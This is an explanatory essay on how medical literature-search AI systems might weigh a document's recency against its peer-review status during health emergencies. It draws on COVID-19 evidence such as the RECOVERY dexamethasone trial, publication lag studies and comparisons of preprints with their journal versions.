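# Weighing recency against peer review in medical literature-search AI during health emergencies

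## Preprints, peer review and AI that answers from the medical literature

A literature-search AI finds medical documents relevant to a question and writes an answer citing them. Doctors use such systems while treating patients, and members of the public put similar questions to general chatbots. Any such system needs a rule, explicit or not, for how much weight to give a document's date and how much to give peer review, meaning review by outside experts before publication. The rule rarely matters much for a question about high blood pressure, because decades of reviewed trials exist and one more paper seldom overturns them, but it can determine the answer early in an epidemic.

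Suppose a new coronavirus has been spreading for three weeks, and a hospital doctor asks a literature-search AI whether to give a corticosteroid (a drug that reduces inflammation) to a patient who has pneumonia from the virus and needs oxygen. The newest source is a preprint, posted two days ago and not yet peer reviewed, in which doctors at one hospital compare 40 patients who received a corticosteroid with 40 who did not. Fewer of the treated patients died. The best peer-reviewed source is an old journal article about SARS, the disease that a related coronavirus caused in 2003. It reported no clear benefit from corticosteroids and some signs of harm. A system that favours the newest source will answer yes, while one that favours the reviewed source will answer no.

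The example is invented, but something similar happened with COVID-19. Early in 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised doctors not to give corticosteroids routinely, largely because of studies of SARS and other infections. In June 2020 investigators in RECOVERY, a large British trial, found that the corticosteroid dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among others who needed oxygen. They posted the results online some weeks before a journal published them.

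The newer answer turned out to be right, but the 80-patient comparison would have been a poor reason to believe it, because the doctors chose who got the drug and may have chosen the patients most likely to live. In RECOVERY, a randomised trial, chance alone decided which patients got the treatment, so any other difference between the groups was also due to chance.

### What screening and peer review check

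A preprint is a complete research manuscript posted publicly before any journal has finished reviewing it. The main server for clinical research is medRxiv, founded by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Yale University and the publisher BMJ. According to medRxiv (2022), staff first check that a submission is a research paper of an accepted type, that an ethics body has approved or exempted the study, that any clinical trial has a registration number and that nothing in the text could identify a patient. Software checks the text for plagiarism. Volunteer clinicians and other health professionals then judge whether the manuscript is health research with methods and data, and whether posting it could harm the public. Screening typically takes two to four days.

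Nobody in that sequence is responsible for judging whether the findings are correct. When the server launched, the medical news site MDedge reported that screeners would not scrutinise study design or the strength of the science. Some papers are removed because of the harm question, such as those that might lead people to ignore important public health measures, but that question concerns the consequences of a claim more than its truth.

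medRxiv does not accept case reports or case series, which are often the first things doctors write about a new disease, and it takes manuscripts only in English. A search of medRxiv may therefore miss the newest document about an outbreak.

In peer review, outside experts assess a manuscript and advise a journal whether to accept it, request revisions or reject it. They look for weaknesses in the assumptions, methods and conclusions, and the editors usually hold the paper back until the authors have dealt with the objections. A good reviewer of the 80-patient manuscript would ask how the doctors chose the patients they treated, and might make the authors tone down their conclusion.

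Reviewers rarely look at the raw data. They read the authors' account of it, so peer review is reasonably good at checking reasoning but weak at detecting fabrication. In May 2020 the *Lancet* published a peer-reviewed paper on hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug. The paper supposedly drew on the hospital records of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients. Three of its authors retracted it within two weeks because Surgisphere, the company that supplied the records, would not let independent auditors see them.

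A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The preprint equivalent is a withdrawal. When authors withdraw a manuscript from medRxiv, the server posts their reason and marks the file "Withdrawn", but keeps the original available. A search system that copied the file before it was marked will keep serving the unmarked version until someone updates its copy.

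The label "unreviewed" is also imprecise, and a yes-or-no field for review status doesn't record where a preprint is in the process. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021) note in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* that journals reject almost half of submissions even after a lengthy review, and that the authors must then submit elsewhere. A preprint with no journal version might be a week old, halfway through review, or on its third rejection. Some journals now post their reviewers' reports beside the preprint before they publish the paper, so a manuscript can have been reviewed without having been accepted.

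### From the question to a cited answer

Most literature-search AI uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from documents that the system fetches for that question. A document's date and peer-review status can affect the result at every step.

The process starts with the corpus, the set of documents the system can retrieve. In *OpenEvidence*, a review for a library journal, Philip and Kurian (2026) describe the most popular of these tools among American doctors as a service that answers from peer-reviewed material and has partnerships with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *Lancet*. Choosing the corpus is the bluntest way to account for review status. If the builders leave preprints out, no later adjustment can show the doctor in the example the 80-patient study. Recency depends on how often they update the corpus, since a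 month-old copy contains nothing about an outbreak in its third week.

Retrieval then selects a few documents that resemble the question. *M-Eval* (2025), a research system for checking medical claims against several papers at once, searches PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. It ranks documents with BM25, a formula that scores them by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, and keeps the top 15. A builder can add a date limit at this step.

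A passage's resemblance to the question is a crude test of its relevance. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) draws on 80,482 expert annotations of the output of medical RAG systems at successive stages. Of the top 16 passages retrieved for each question, only 21.8% were relevant. Retrieving more passages slowly improved coverage of the information needed for a correct answer, but also added more irrelevant text. Retrieval is probably less accurate during an outbreak, since papers on SARS and the new coronavirus share most of their vocabulary, and the new virus may not have a settled name by the third week.

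Reranking is a second step that reorders the fetched documents before the model reads them. At this step, a system can apply a recency weight (the part of a document's ranking score that depends on its date) and a review-status weight (the part that depends on whether it was peer reviewed, and where). *META-RAG* (2025), for example, gives each article 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent, then uses a language model to judge the rigour of the methods. Its listed inputs do not include peer review, so a design like this can account for peer review only through the choice of which documents to search.

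In the generation step, the model reads the top documents and writes the answer. It can use dates and review status only if the system provides them with the text. If the system provides only the abstracts, the model may be unable to tell a preprint from a journal article.

In the last step, the system links its statements to their sources. A developer can print the date beside each link and mark preprints "not peer reviewed", which leaves some of the weighing to the reader. The links don't guarantee that the statements are accurate. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found that the tool avoided made-up citations but sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately.

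### Why certainty is a separate matter

Neither a date nor a journal's name tells a doctor how far to trust a result. The most widely used method for judging that is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which sorts evidence into high, moderate, low or very low certainty. A GRADE panel takes one outcome at a time, say death within 28 days, and rates all the studies that bear on it together. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what happened without assigning the treatment, traditionally starts at low. The panel then marks the evidence down for any of five reasons:

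- flaws in how the researchers ran the studies (risk of bias)
- results that disagree from study to study
- indirect evidence, meaning evidence about a different population, pathogen, treatment or outcome from the one in question
- too few patients for a precise estimate
- signs that studies with unwelcome results never came out

It can also mark observational evidence up, for instance when the effect is very large.

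The list includes neither date nor peer review. The 80-patient preprint would start at low and fall to very low because of how the doctors chose the patients and how few there were, and acceptance by a journal would change neither fact. The SARS article would be marked down because it concerns a different virus, which was already true on the day it came out.

A recency weight is a rough proxy for whether evidence is direct, on the theory that newer papers are more likely to concern the current virus. A review-status weight is a rough proxy for the risk of bias. Both are easy to compute, which is no doubt part of their appeal, but both can be badly wrong about a particular paper.

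Study design is a better guide than recency or peer review, but publication labels indicate it only roughly. The scale in *M-Eval* puts a phase I trial, typically a small early test of safety, on the same level as a randomised controlled trial. In July, Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that OpenEvidence had added a feature that applies the GRADE framework to the medical literature in real time. A grade for a single source would be narrower than a GRADE panel's judgement, which covers a whole body of evidence.

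The table sorts documents by the two properties a search system can read most easily. "New" and "old" are relative to when somebody asks the question.

| | Peer reviewed | Not peer reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | The *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine, May 2020: observational, on records that nobody could verify, retracted in June | The RECOVERY preprint on dexamethasone, June 2020: a large randomised trial whose main result held up |
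| **Old** | Studies of corticosteroids for SARS, as doctors read them in early 2020: sound or not, they concerned another virus | A preprint from spring 2020 on the incubation period of the original coronavirus, never published in a journal, that turns up in a search during the Omicron wave of 2021–22 |

The top row is a problem for any simple rule. Within about a month, a leading journal published a paper that it had to retract, and a preprint server posted one of the most useful findings of the pandemic. The bottom right cell gets less attention, but it keeps filling up, since roughly a third of life-science preprints never reach a journal, according to estimates that Fraser and colleagues cite.

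### What a health emergency changes

The WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) when an outbreak is serious enough that it may need a coordinated international response. It did so for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, when there was very little peer-reviewed evidence about the disease to search.

Fraser and colleagues counted over 19,000 publications on COVID-19 by the end of April 2020, about 35% of them preprints, and more than 125,000 by the end of October, when the share of preprints had fallen to about a quarter. In the ten months to the end of October, medRxiv and bioRxiv, a server for biology, received 10,232 COVID-19 preprints. bioRxiv had received only 10 on Ebola during the whole West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, and 78 on Zika during the epidemic of 2015 to 2016. The COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv were about a third shorter than others from the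 same months, which may mean they were less finished when posted, though length is weak evidence of that.

The facts also change during an emergency as the virus mutates and hospitals revise standard care, so an estimate that was correct in March may mislead in September. Meanwhile, a doctor with a patient on oxygen has to decide today, and withholding the drug until reviewed evidence arrives is also a treatment decision. Before the pandemic, the median life-science preprint took 166 days to appear in a journal. Doctors can face the same problem with a known pathogen, as they have in the 2026 epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a less common relative of the better-studied Zaire strain of Ebola.

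### How many people ask

The best figures on doctors' use of AI come from a study of OpenEvidence that *JAMA* published on 15 October 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the number of clinicians using OpenEvidence each month, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 American clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, sent about 271 million questions over the whole period.

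Other published figures are higher or measure something else. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* repeats an NBC News figure that about 65% of US doctors used the chatbot in April 2026. The *JAMA* study is more reliable, although three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. It measured only use, not whether the answers were right.

A third of the physicians' questions were about treatment and management, as in the example above, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis. According to Nonalgorithmic, many questions came from clinicians asking about a field other than their own, with the share ranging from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. These doctors are the least likely to notice that a cited paper concerns the wrong virus, and many of them would be on the front line in an outbreak.

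In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report a June 2026 survey in which 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 22% said they use them for information about treatments. In *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), KFF found that 32% had done so in the past year, most of whom wanted quick advice. By its own count, OpenAI reports in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

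## How long peer review takes and what waiting costs

A literature-search AI that uses only peer-reviewed sources receives every new finding late. Before the pandemic, the median publication lag, the time between when a preprint is posted and when the same study appears in a journal, was 166 days. Little of that time is spent reading, since a reviewer usually spends only a few hours on a manuscript.

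### Where the time goes

Many authors post a preprint at about the time they submit the manuscript to a journal. An editor then rejects the manuscript or looks for reviewers, and finding them can be slow. *Peer Review in a General Medical Research Journal* covers 5,013 manuscripts for which one journal sought reviews between January 2019 and June 2021. Before the pandemic, the editors invited an average of six people per manuscript to get the reviews they needed. During the pandemic they invited seven, while the journal's load rose from about 30 manuscripts a week to 46. In each period, about 39% of those invited agreed.

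Revision can mean new analyses and a second round of review, and a rejected paper goes through all of this again at another journal. After acceptance, journal staff edit and typeset the paper and put it online. A tool that searches PubMed still cannot find the article until PubMed adds a record, which normally takes days at most. The lag studies measure only up to journal publication, so their figures don't include this last step.

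Journals accepted and published papers on COVID-19 faster than papers on MERS, another coronavirus disease. *Global academic response to COVID‐19* reports a median time from submission to acceptance of 5 days for COVID-19 papers and 71.5 days for MERS papers. The median time from acceptance to publication was 5 days for COVID-19 and 22.5 days for MERS, so most of the time saved was before acceptance. Short papers don't fully explain the difference, because full-length COVID-19 papers took a median of 6 days. The figures combine the time spent finding reviewers, reviewing and revising, so they don't show which of these steps journals shortened.

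Editors at five ear, nose and throat journals prioritized COVID-19 papers during the pandemic. *Fast-Tracking of Publication Times of Otolaryngology Papers During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the journals' median times to acceptance ranged from 6 to 34 days for these papers and from 46 to 127 days for other papers submitted in the same period. Production also sped up for COVID-19 papers in four of the five journals.

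### What the lag studies measured

Four studies give medians for the whole interval from preprint to journal, and the longest is about six times the shortest.

Carvalho, Fuller and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of COVID-19-Related Publications and Lag Times*, studied 125 top-ranked general medical journals in the first half of 2020 and found a median lag of 32 days. Fraser and colleagues studied preprints posted on bioRxiv and medRxiv from January to October 2020 and found a lag of 68 days for those on COVID-19 and 116 days for the rest. Drzymalla, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19-Related manuscripts*, followed 39,243 COVID-19 preprints posted on eight servers in 2020 and 2021. They found journal versions of 7,712 (20%), with a median lag of 178 days.

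Salholz-Hillel, Pugh-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Dissemination of Registered COVID-19 Clinical Trials (DIRECCT)*, started from trial registries instead and searched for the results of 1,643 trials with a registered completion date by June 2021. They found preprints for 194 trials, 86 of which had become full journal articles. The median lag from preprint to article was 198 days.

| Study | What it counted | Median lag for COVID-19 |
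|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | Papers already in leading general medical journals by June 2020 | 32 days |
| Fraser and colleagues | bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints already in a journal by October 2020 | 68 days |
| Drzymalla and colleagues | Preprints from eight servers, 2020–21, adjusted for those still waiting | 178 days |
| Salholz-Hillel and colleagues | Preprints of registered trials, adjusted for those still waiting | 198 days |

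Much of the spread comes from how the studies treated preprints that had not yet been published in a journal. A preprint posted on 1 September 2020 counted toward the 68-day median only if a journal published it within two months. Slower preprints were left out, so the median is too short. The same cut-off probably explains most of the difference between the 116 days for ordinary preprints in that study and the usual 166. Since it applied to both groups, the 48-day advantage for COVID-19 papers is more trustworthy than either median.

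Statisticians call an unfinished wait censored. The two later studies handled censored waits with the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats a preprint still unpublished after 100 days as a wait of at least 100 days. For each day after posting, the method calculates the share of preprints still waiting and under observation that a journal published that day, then combines the daily shares into a curve.

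Drzymalla and colleagues also used a "cure model", which medical statisticians use when some patients will never relapse. Here the "cured" are the preprints that will never be published in a journal, an estimated 76.5% of the whole set and 55.5% of those on bioRxiv and medRxiv. The 178 days can therefore describe only the minority that are published in a journal. The full set has no median time to journal publication, because fewer than half of the preprints ever reach that point.

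The 20% is probably too low. The researchers warn that their links between preprints and articles were incomplete. Research Square hosted 21% of the preprints but accounts for only 0.7% of the matched articles, which looks more like missing links than journals rejecting most of them. On bioRxiv and medRxiv, where the links are better, 36% had reached a journal. The share was about half in biochemistry but only 29% in epidemiology, which studies how disease spreads, so a corpus of only reviewed papers lacks much of what people ask about in an outbreak.

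The lag also depends on the journal and the date. Leading journals could choose which papers to rush, and they rushed most in early 2020. Drzymalla and colleagues concluded that the lag for COVID-19 was gradually returning to normal. Their figure of 178 days may be a little low, because the main database recorded only the date of each preprint's latest version. For bioRxiv and medRxiv, they could count from the first version, and the median was 205 days.

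### Dexamethasone in June and July 2020

The RECOVERY investigators assigned 2,104 hospital patients to dexamethasone, at 6 mg a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 to usual care alone. The result then came out in stages:

- **28 May:** The committee monitoring the data saw fewer deaths with dexamethasone overall, but signs of harm in patients who did not need oxygen. As *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* explains, this made it important to complete the follow-up before any announcement.
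- **8 June:** The investigators stopped recruiting patients for the comparison.
- **16 June:** They announced the result in a press release, University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020). It gave the main figures and estimated that treating about 8 patients on ventilators, or about 25 on oxygen alone, would prevent one death.
- **22 June:** They posted the preprint, Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020), *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*.
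- **17 July:** The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a preliminary version online.

The journal article came 25 days after the preprint and 31 days after the press release, which is very fast by the standards above. The final figures, from Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), cover deaths within 28 days, grouped by the breathing support patients were receiving when they joined the trial. They differ only slightly from those in the preprint.

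| Breathing support | Dexamethasone | Usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |

A rate ratio below 1 means that patients on dexamethasone died at a lower rate. The interval in the bottom row includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the drug harms people who need no oxygen, but it provided no reason to give them the drug.

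Doctors changed their prescribing before the preprint or journal article appeared. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, followed patients in 237 British hospitals. Among those on oxygen, the share receiving a corticosteroid jumped from 29% to 49% on 16 June. British guidance changed the same day, so the jump cannot be credited to the press release alone.

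The American data separate the two better, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not recommend dexamethasone until 25 June. La, Fillmore and colleagues (2022), in *Factors associated with the speed and scope of diffusion of COVID-19 therapeutics*, studied the national system of veterans' hospitals, where the share of all inpatients receiving the drug, with or without COVID-19, rose from 0.35% before the announcement to 2.7% on the day it was made. The journal article had no visible effect. McCreary, Kip and colleagues (2022), in *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic*, also saw no effect from the article in 22 hospitals in Pennsylvania and New York, although their weekly figures are too coarse to separate the effect of the press release from that of the preprint.

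Some doctors objected to this. *Dexamethasone for COVID*, a post on the emergency-medicine blog First10EM, called a week with nothing but a press release "a really bad way to practice medicine". But NEJM Journal Watch's *Dexamethasone Improves Survival in COVID-19* argued on 21 June 2020 that the result should change practice before the paper came out. The preprint resolved much of the objection by letting readers examine the methods 25 days before the journal did. A search tool restricted to journal articles would have missed the trial for a month after many of the tool's users had started acting on the results.

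### Counting the cost of a delay

When a new treatment works, a rough sum gives the price of waiting:

*lives lost = absolute risk reduction × eligible patients per day × days of delay*

The absolute risk reduction is the death rate without the treatment minus the death rate with it. In RECOVERY it was 12.1 percentage points for patients on ventilators and 2.9 points for those on oxygen alone.

In a hypothetical country, 20 patients a day go onto ventilators and another 100 start oxygen. Nobody gets dexamethasone until doctors accept the result, and then everybody does. Each day of waiting leads to 20 × 0.121, or 2.4, avoidable deaths in the ventilator group and 100 × 0.029, or 2.9, in the oxygen group, for a total of 5.3. The 25 days between the RECOVERY preprint and the journal article would lead to about 133 avoidable deaths, and a lag of 178 days would lead to nearly 950 if the epidemic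 continued at the same pace.

These numbers are a bit low because the dexamethasone group happened to be 1.1 years older on average. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020) used adjusted reductions of 12.3 and 4.2 points, which would raise the invented country's loss to 6.7 lives a day.

Knowlson and Torgerson also did this calculation for the United Kingdom, where hospitals admitted about 6,980 COVID-19 patients between 16 June and 15 July 2020. They assumed that 83% could take the drug and that about three-quarters of those needed oxygen or a ventilator, and estimated that it would have saved 260 lives in the month. They concluded that waiting for journal publication would probably have led to more than 200 additional deaths.

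That is likely an overestimate, because it assumes that every eligible patient got the drug at once and that none would have got it otherwise. Närhi and colleagues found a jump in use of about 20 percentage points. The estimate should therefore be multiplied by the share of patients whose treatment changes. If that share is 20%, the British figure falls to about 50, rising as more doctors took up the drug.

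COVID-19 admissions were also relatively low in June. Based on Knowlson and Torgerson's figures, British hospitals admitted about 23,000 COVID-19 patients in the eight days to 9 April, a daily rate about twelve times that of the later period. A month's delay in April would have done far more harm.

Peer review was not the largest delay, though. Knowlson and Torgerson estimate that if hospitals had enrolled half of their eligible patients, RECOVERY could have reported by 9 April and saved another 2,880 lives. Most trials were much slower than RECOVERY. Salholz-Hillel and colleagues estimate that a trial had a 12.5% chance of reporting results anywhere within three months of its registered completion, and a 32.8% chance within a year. A search system that favours preprints still can't find results that haven't been reported anywhere.

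### When waiting saves lives

Suppose a preprint wrongly reports a benefit, and the drug actually raises the death rate from 14.0% to 17.8%. These are the rates for RECOVERY patients who needed no oxygen, and this example treats the harm as certain. With 100 eligible patients a day, acting on the preprint would cause 3.8 additional deaths a day, so waiting 25 days for the journal version would prevent 95 deaths.

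Waiting for peer review protects patients during the 25 days even if the reviewers miss the mistake, because nobody takes the drug in that time. If the reviewers catch it, the protection continues afterward.

For every 100 patients a day on oxygen alone, waiting leads to 2.9 more deaths a day if the claim of benefit is true and, in the invented case, prevents 3.8 if it is false. Acting at once therefore saves more lives on average when the probability that the claim is true exceeds 3.8 ÷ (2.9 + 3.8), or about 57%. A large randomised trial should easily raise the probability above that threshold, while a comparison of 80 patients chosen by their doctors might not. The threshold changes with the size of the possible benefit and harm. A drug that has no effect adds no deaths from either waiting or acting.

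Waiting for peer review can be the riskier choice when an unreviewed study finds that a drug already in use does harm or doesn't work. In the last week of March 2020, 81.5% of COVID-19 patients admitted to intensive care in US veterans' hospitals received hydroxychloroquine. By mid-May, the share had fallen to 3.9%. La and colleagues found that this rapid fall appeared to follow a 16 April preprint that suggested worse outcomes with high doses of chloroquine, a closely related drug. Doctors who waited for a journal article would have kept prescribing hydroxychloroquine for longer.

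RECOVERY also tested hydroxychloroquine. The investigators announced on 5 June that it had shown no benefit, but the journal article did not appear until 8 October, 125 days later.

### Whether journals could simply go faster

One reply is that journals should review urgent work in days so that nobody has to rely on preprints. They have shown that they can. *Open science saves lives* cites an analysis by Palayew and colleagues that found a median reviewing time of six days for COVID-19 manuscripts from the first months of 2020. If six days were the whole delay, the invented country would lose about 32 lives instead of 133, and the case for using preprints would be much weaker.

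But publication did not speed up evenly, and the gains faded. Studies cited in *No time for that now!* estimate that journals cut the time from submission to publication by nearly half, while one described in *Open science saves lives* estimates that they cut it by a factor of 10 to 15. In medical education, a less urgent field, *Time to Publication in Medical Education Journals* found that COVID-19 papers in the last part of 2019–2022 took an average of 157 days, against 174 for others. Prioritizing some papers also works only while most papers can wait, because the same pool of volunteers reviews them all.

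It is also unclear how much checking the fastest reviews involved. Palayew and colleagues could not tell whether some manuscripts had been reviewed at all. A few papers that journals hurried through later proved unreliable. If a six-day review checks very little, it avoids most of the delay but leaves much less reason to prefer the journal version.

Even an important trial may wait months for journal publication. The RECOVERY team posted its hydroxychloroquine preprint on 15 July 2020, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the result in October, 85 days later. The same journal had published the team's dexamethasone article on 17 July, 25 days after its preprint.

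## How much peer review changes a study's findings

How much a search system gains by waiting for journal publication depends on how often the reviewed version of a study differs from the preprint, and on whether the differences matter. Researchers measure this by comparing preprints with the journal articles that later reported the same work. Numbers and wording often change, but the main conclusion seldom does, especially in clinical trials.

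### What the paired studies found

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, found 152 randomised trials posted as preprints in 2021. By October 2022, journals had published 119 of them. Two reviewers compared the two versions of each published trial for differences in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions. In 65 pairs (55%) they found at least one difference, but the main conclusion changed in only 2.

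Most of the differences hardly affected the estimates. The main result differed numerically in 33 pairs. Where both versions gave it as an odds ratio, Bai and colleagues divided the journal's figure by the preprint's. The median ratio was 1.01, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.00 and 1.04. In one of the two trials whose conclusion changed, a new statistical method changed the finding from no benefit to benefit. In the other, the preprint reported a benefit, but the authors withdrew it because of errors in the analysis, and the journal article reported no benefit.

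In *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024) compared 109 pairs of preprints and journal articles reporting trials of COVID-19 drugs, using data from COVID-NMA, a continually updated systematic review. They checked the numbers of patients and events behind five outcomes, including death within 28 days and serious side effects. Everything matched in 81 pairs. In nine, small differences in the counts shifted an effect estimate slightly, and some journal versions added or dropped an outcome. No trial's conclusion changed. However, the researchers excluded 13 trials whose preprints gave only interim results, and a doctor searching in 2020 would have found those preprints along with the rest.

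Studies that cover more kinds of research find more changes. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, started from every preprint first posted on medRxiv in September 2020 and compared 547 of them, 450 of which were observational, with their published versions. The main numerical results were identical in 81.1% of the pairs that reported them, and the interpretation was the same or similar in 96.2% of all pairs. In 10 of the 21 pairs whose interpretation changed, the primary end point (the outcome a study mainly sets out to measure) had also changed.

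Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues (2023), in *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, followed 329 preprints on topics such as screening and vaccination. Journals published 161 of them within a year. The size of the main effect changed in 27 of the 161. In 7 of those 27, the change was more than 25% or came from a switch of outcome or measure. The substance of the conclusion changed in 5 of the 161.

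Two studies from the first year of the pandemic are less reassuring. Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, found a change in the results or the abstract's conclusion in 36 of 66 preprint-article pairs. Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*, checked 182 preprints cited in COVID-19 research papers in the *BMJ*, the *Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Journals had published 124 of these preprints. The data had changed in 54 of them, and the conclusion had also changed in 18 of those 54.

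In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) compared the abstracts and figures of 184 preprints with those of their journal versions, all published by the end of April 2020. Four people marked every change of meaning in the abstracts. A main conclusion changed clearly in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the others, but only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. In more than three-quarters of the pairs, the figures and tables stayed the same or were only rearranged.

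Sterian, Samra and colleagues (2024), in an evaluation of early preprints on the 2022 mpox outbreak, traced 76 preprints from the first four months of the emergency. Journals published 60 of them. Numerical results changed in 32 of those, mostly in minor ways, but three studies reversed a main conclusion.

| Study | Pairs | Numerical results changed | Main conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 119 | 33 (28%) | 2 (2%) |
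| Davidson and colleagues | 109 | 9 (8%) | 0 |
| Janda and colleagues | 547 | 101 of 535 (19%) | 21 (4%) |
| Sommer and colleagues | 161 | 27 (17%) | 5 (3%) |
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 66 | 25 (38%) | 19 (29%) |
| Gehanno and colleagues | 124 | 54 (44%) | 18 (15%) |
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 | Not counted separately | 17% on COVID-19, 7% on other topics |
| Sterian and colleagues | 60 | 32 (53%) | 3 reversed (5%) |

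Much of the spread in the last column comes from differences in what the teams counted. Oikonomidi and colleagues recorded a changed conclusion whenever a paper began or stopped expressing uncertainty. The most common change was a caveat added to a claim of benefit. Such a caveat improves the paper, but the doctor might well make the same decision without it. Bai and colleagues counted only changes between benefit and no benefit.

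A changed number doesn't always mean that the preprint was wrong. Gehanno and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 patients in New York that grew from 4,103 people in the preprint to 5,279 in the *BMJ*. The odds ratio for hospital admission among people over 75 fell from 66.8 to 37.9. Both figures indicate a very large risk, and the second draws on more patients. A search system that quoted the preprint would have correctly reported an increased risk but overstated its size.

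The journal's standing is an even weaker guide to the conclusion. Janda and colleagues split their pairs by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. The main results changed in 34% of papers in journals with an impact factor of at least 10, and in 16% of the rest. The interpretation changed in 6.7% and 3.5% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures give little support for a formula that ranks papers higher for appearing in a famous journal.

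Peer review seems to improve what papers disclose. In *Comparison of preprints and their corresponding peer-reviewed publications in the health field*, Zoghbi and colleagues surveyed the comparison studies available by July 2024 and concluded that review improves the reporting of methods, funding and conflicts of interest, while outcomes and conclusions stay largely the same. Among the mpox pairs, seven journal versions declared conflicts of interest that the preprint had not, and six of those versions declared ties to drug or biotechnology companies.

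### The preprints that never reach a journal

All of these comparisons require a published journal article, so they leave out preprints that journals rejected or authors abandoned. If reviewers mostly block weak studies and let sound ones through with light edits, preprints will closely match their published versions, and the comparisons will miss the main benefit of review. Janda and colleagues suggest that this may be happening.

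A simple sum shows how much it could matter. Let *p* be the share of preprints that reach a journal and *c* the share of those whose main conclusion changes. Let *u* be the share of the other preprints whose main conclusion would not survive a competent review. Then:

*share of all preprints with an unreliable conclusion = p × c + (1 − p) × u*

In the trials that Bai and colleagues studied, *p* is 78% and *c* is 1.7%. In the prevention studies, *p* is 49% after a year and *c* is 3.1%. Nobody has measured *u*, so the table includes several values. The calculation assumes that every changed conclusion corrects an error.

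| Assumed *u* | COVID-19 trials | Prevention studies |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for published preprints | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| 25% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 12.2% | 27.1% |
| 100% | 23.0% | 52.6% |

Among trials, the share of preprints with wrong findings stays below one in four even if every unpublished preprint is wrong. Among the prevention studies, it could exceed half. The COVID-19 sample in Brierley and colleagues is nearly useless for estimating this share. Journals had published only 4% of the COVID-19 preprints by the time the team collected its data, so the share could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 97%.

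There is some evidence about *u*, but it conflicts. Bai and colleagues had two reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias. At any given time after posting, an unpublished trial with a low risk of bias was about three times as likely to appear in a journal as one with a high risk. Trials with more than 1,000 patients were about twice as likely to appear as those with 200 or fewer. Whether the treatment worked made no clear difference. The trials that remained unpublished were therefore smaller and at higher risk of bias on average, which suggests that *u* is higher than *c*.

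Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that the trials that journals published were generally similar to those they didn't. One possible reason is that COVID-NMA had rated 80% of the published trials in the middle category, "some concerns", so its ratings could do little to separate good trials from bad. Bai and colleagues' ratings were more evenly spread.

*Enabling Inclusive Systematic Reviews* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to score preprints. Those that journals later published scored higher on average than the rest for originality (6.33 against 5.47), significance (6.95 against 6.01) and presentation (5.23 against 4.70). The gaps are modest, and none of these qualities establishes that a paper is correct. A model could score one paper above another because it is better written, without detecting any flaw in the lower-scoring paper.

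The reasons authors give for not publishing also count against a very high *u*. Sommer and colleagues wrote to 152 authors whose preprints were unpublished. Only 12 replied; 7 said that at least one journal had rejected the paper, and 3 said they had lacked time. The journals' stated reasons included a lack of novelty, too few figures or tables, and a poor fit with the journal's scope, none of which makes a finding false. Oikonomidi and colleagues asked a similar question in 2020, and 107 of the 123 authors who answered had submitted the paper and were still waiting.

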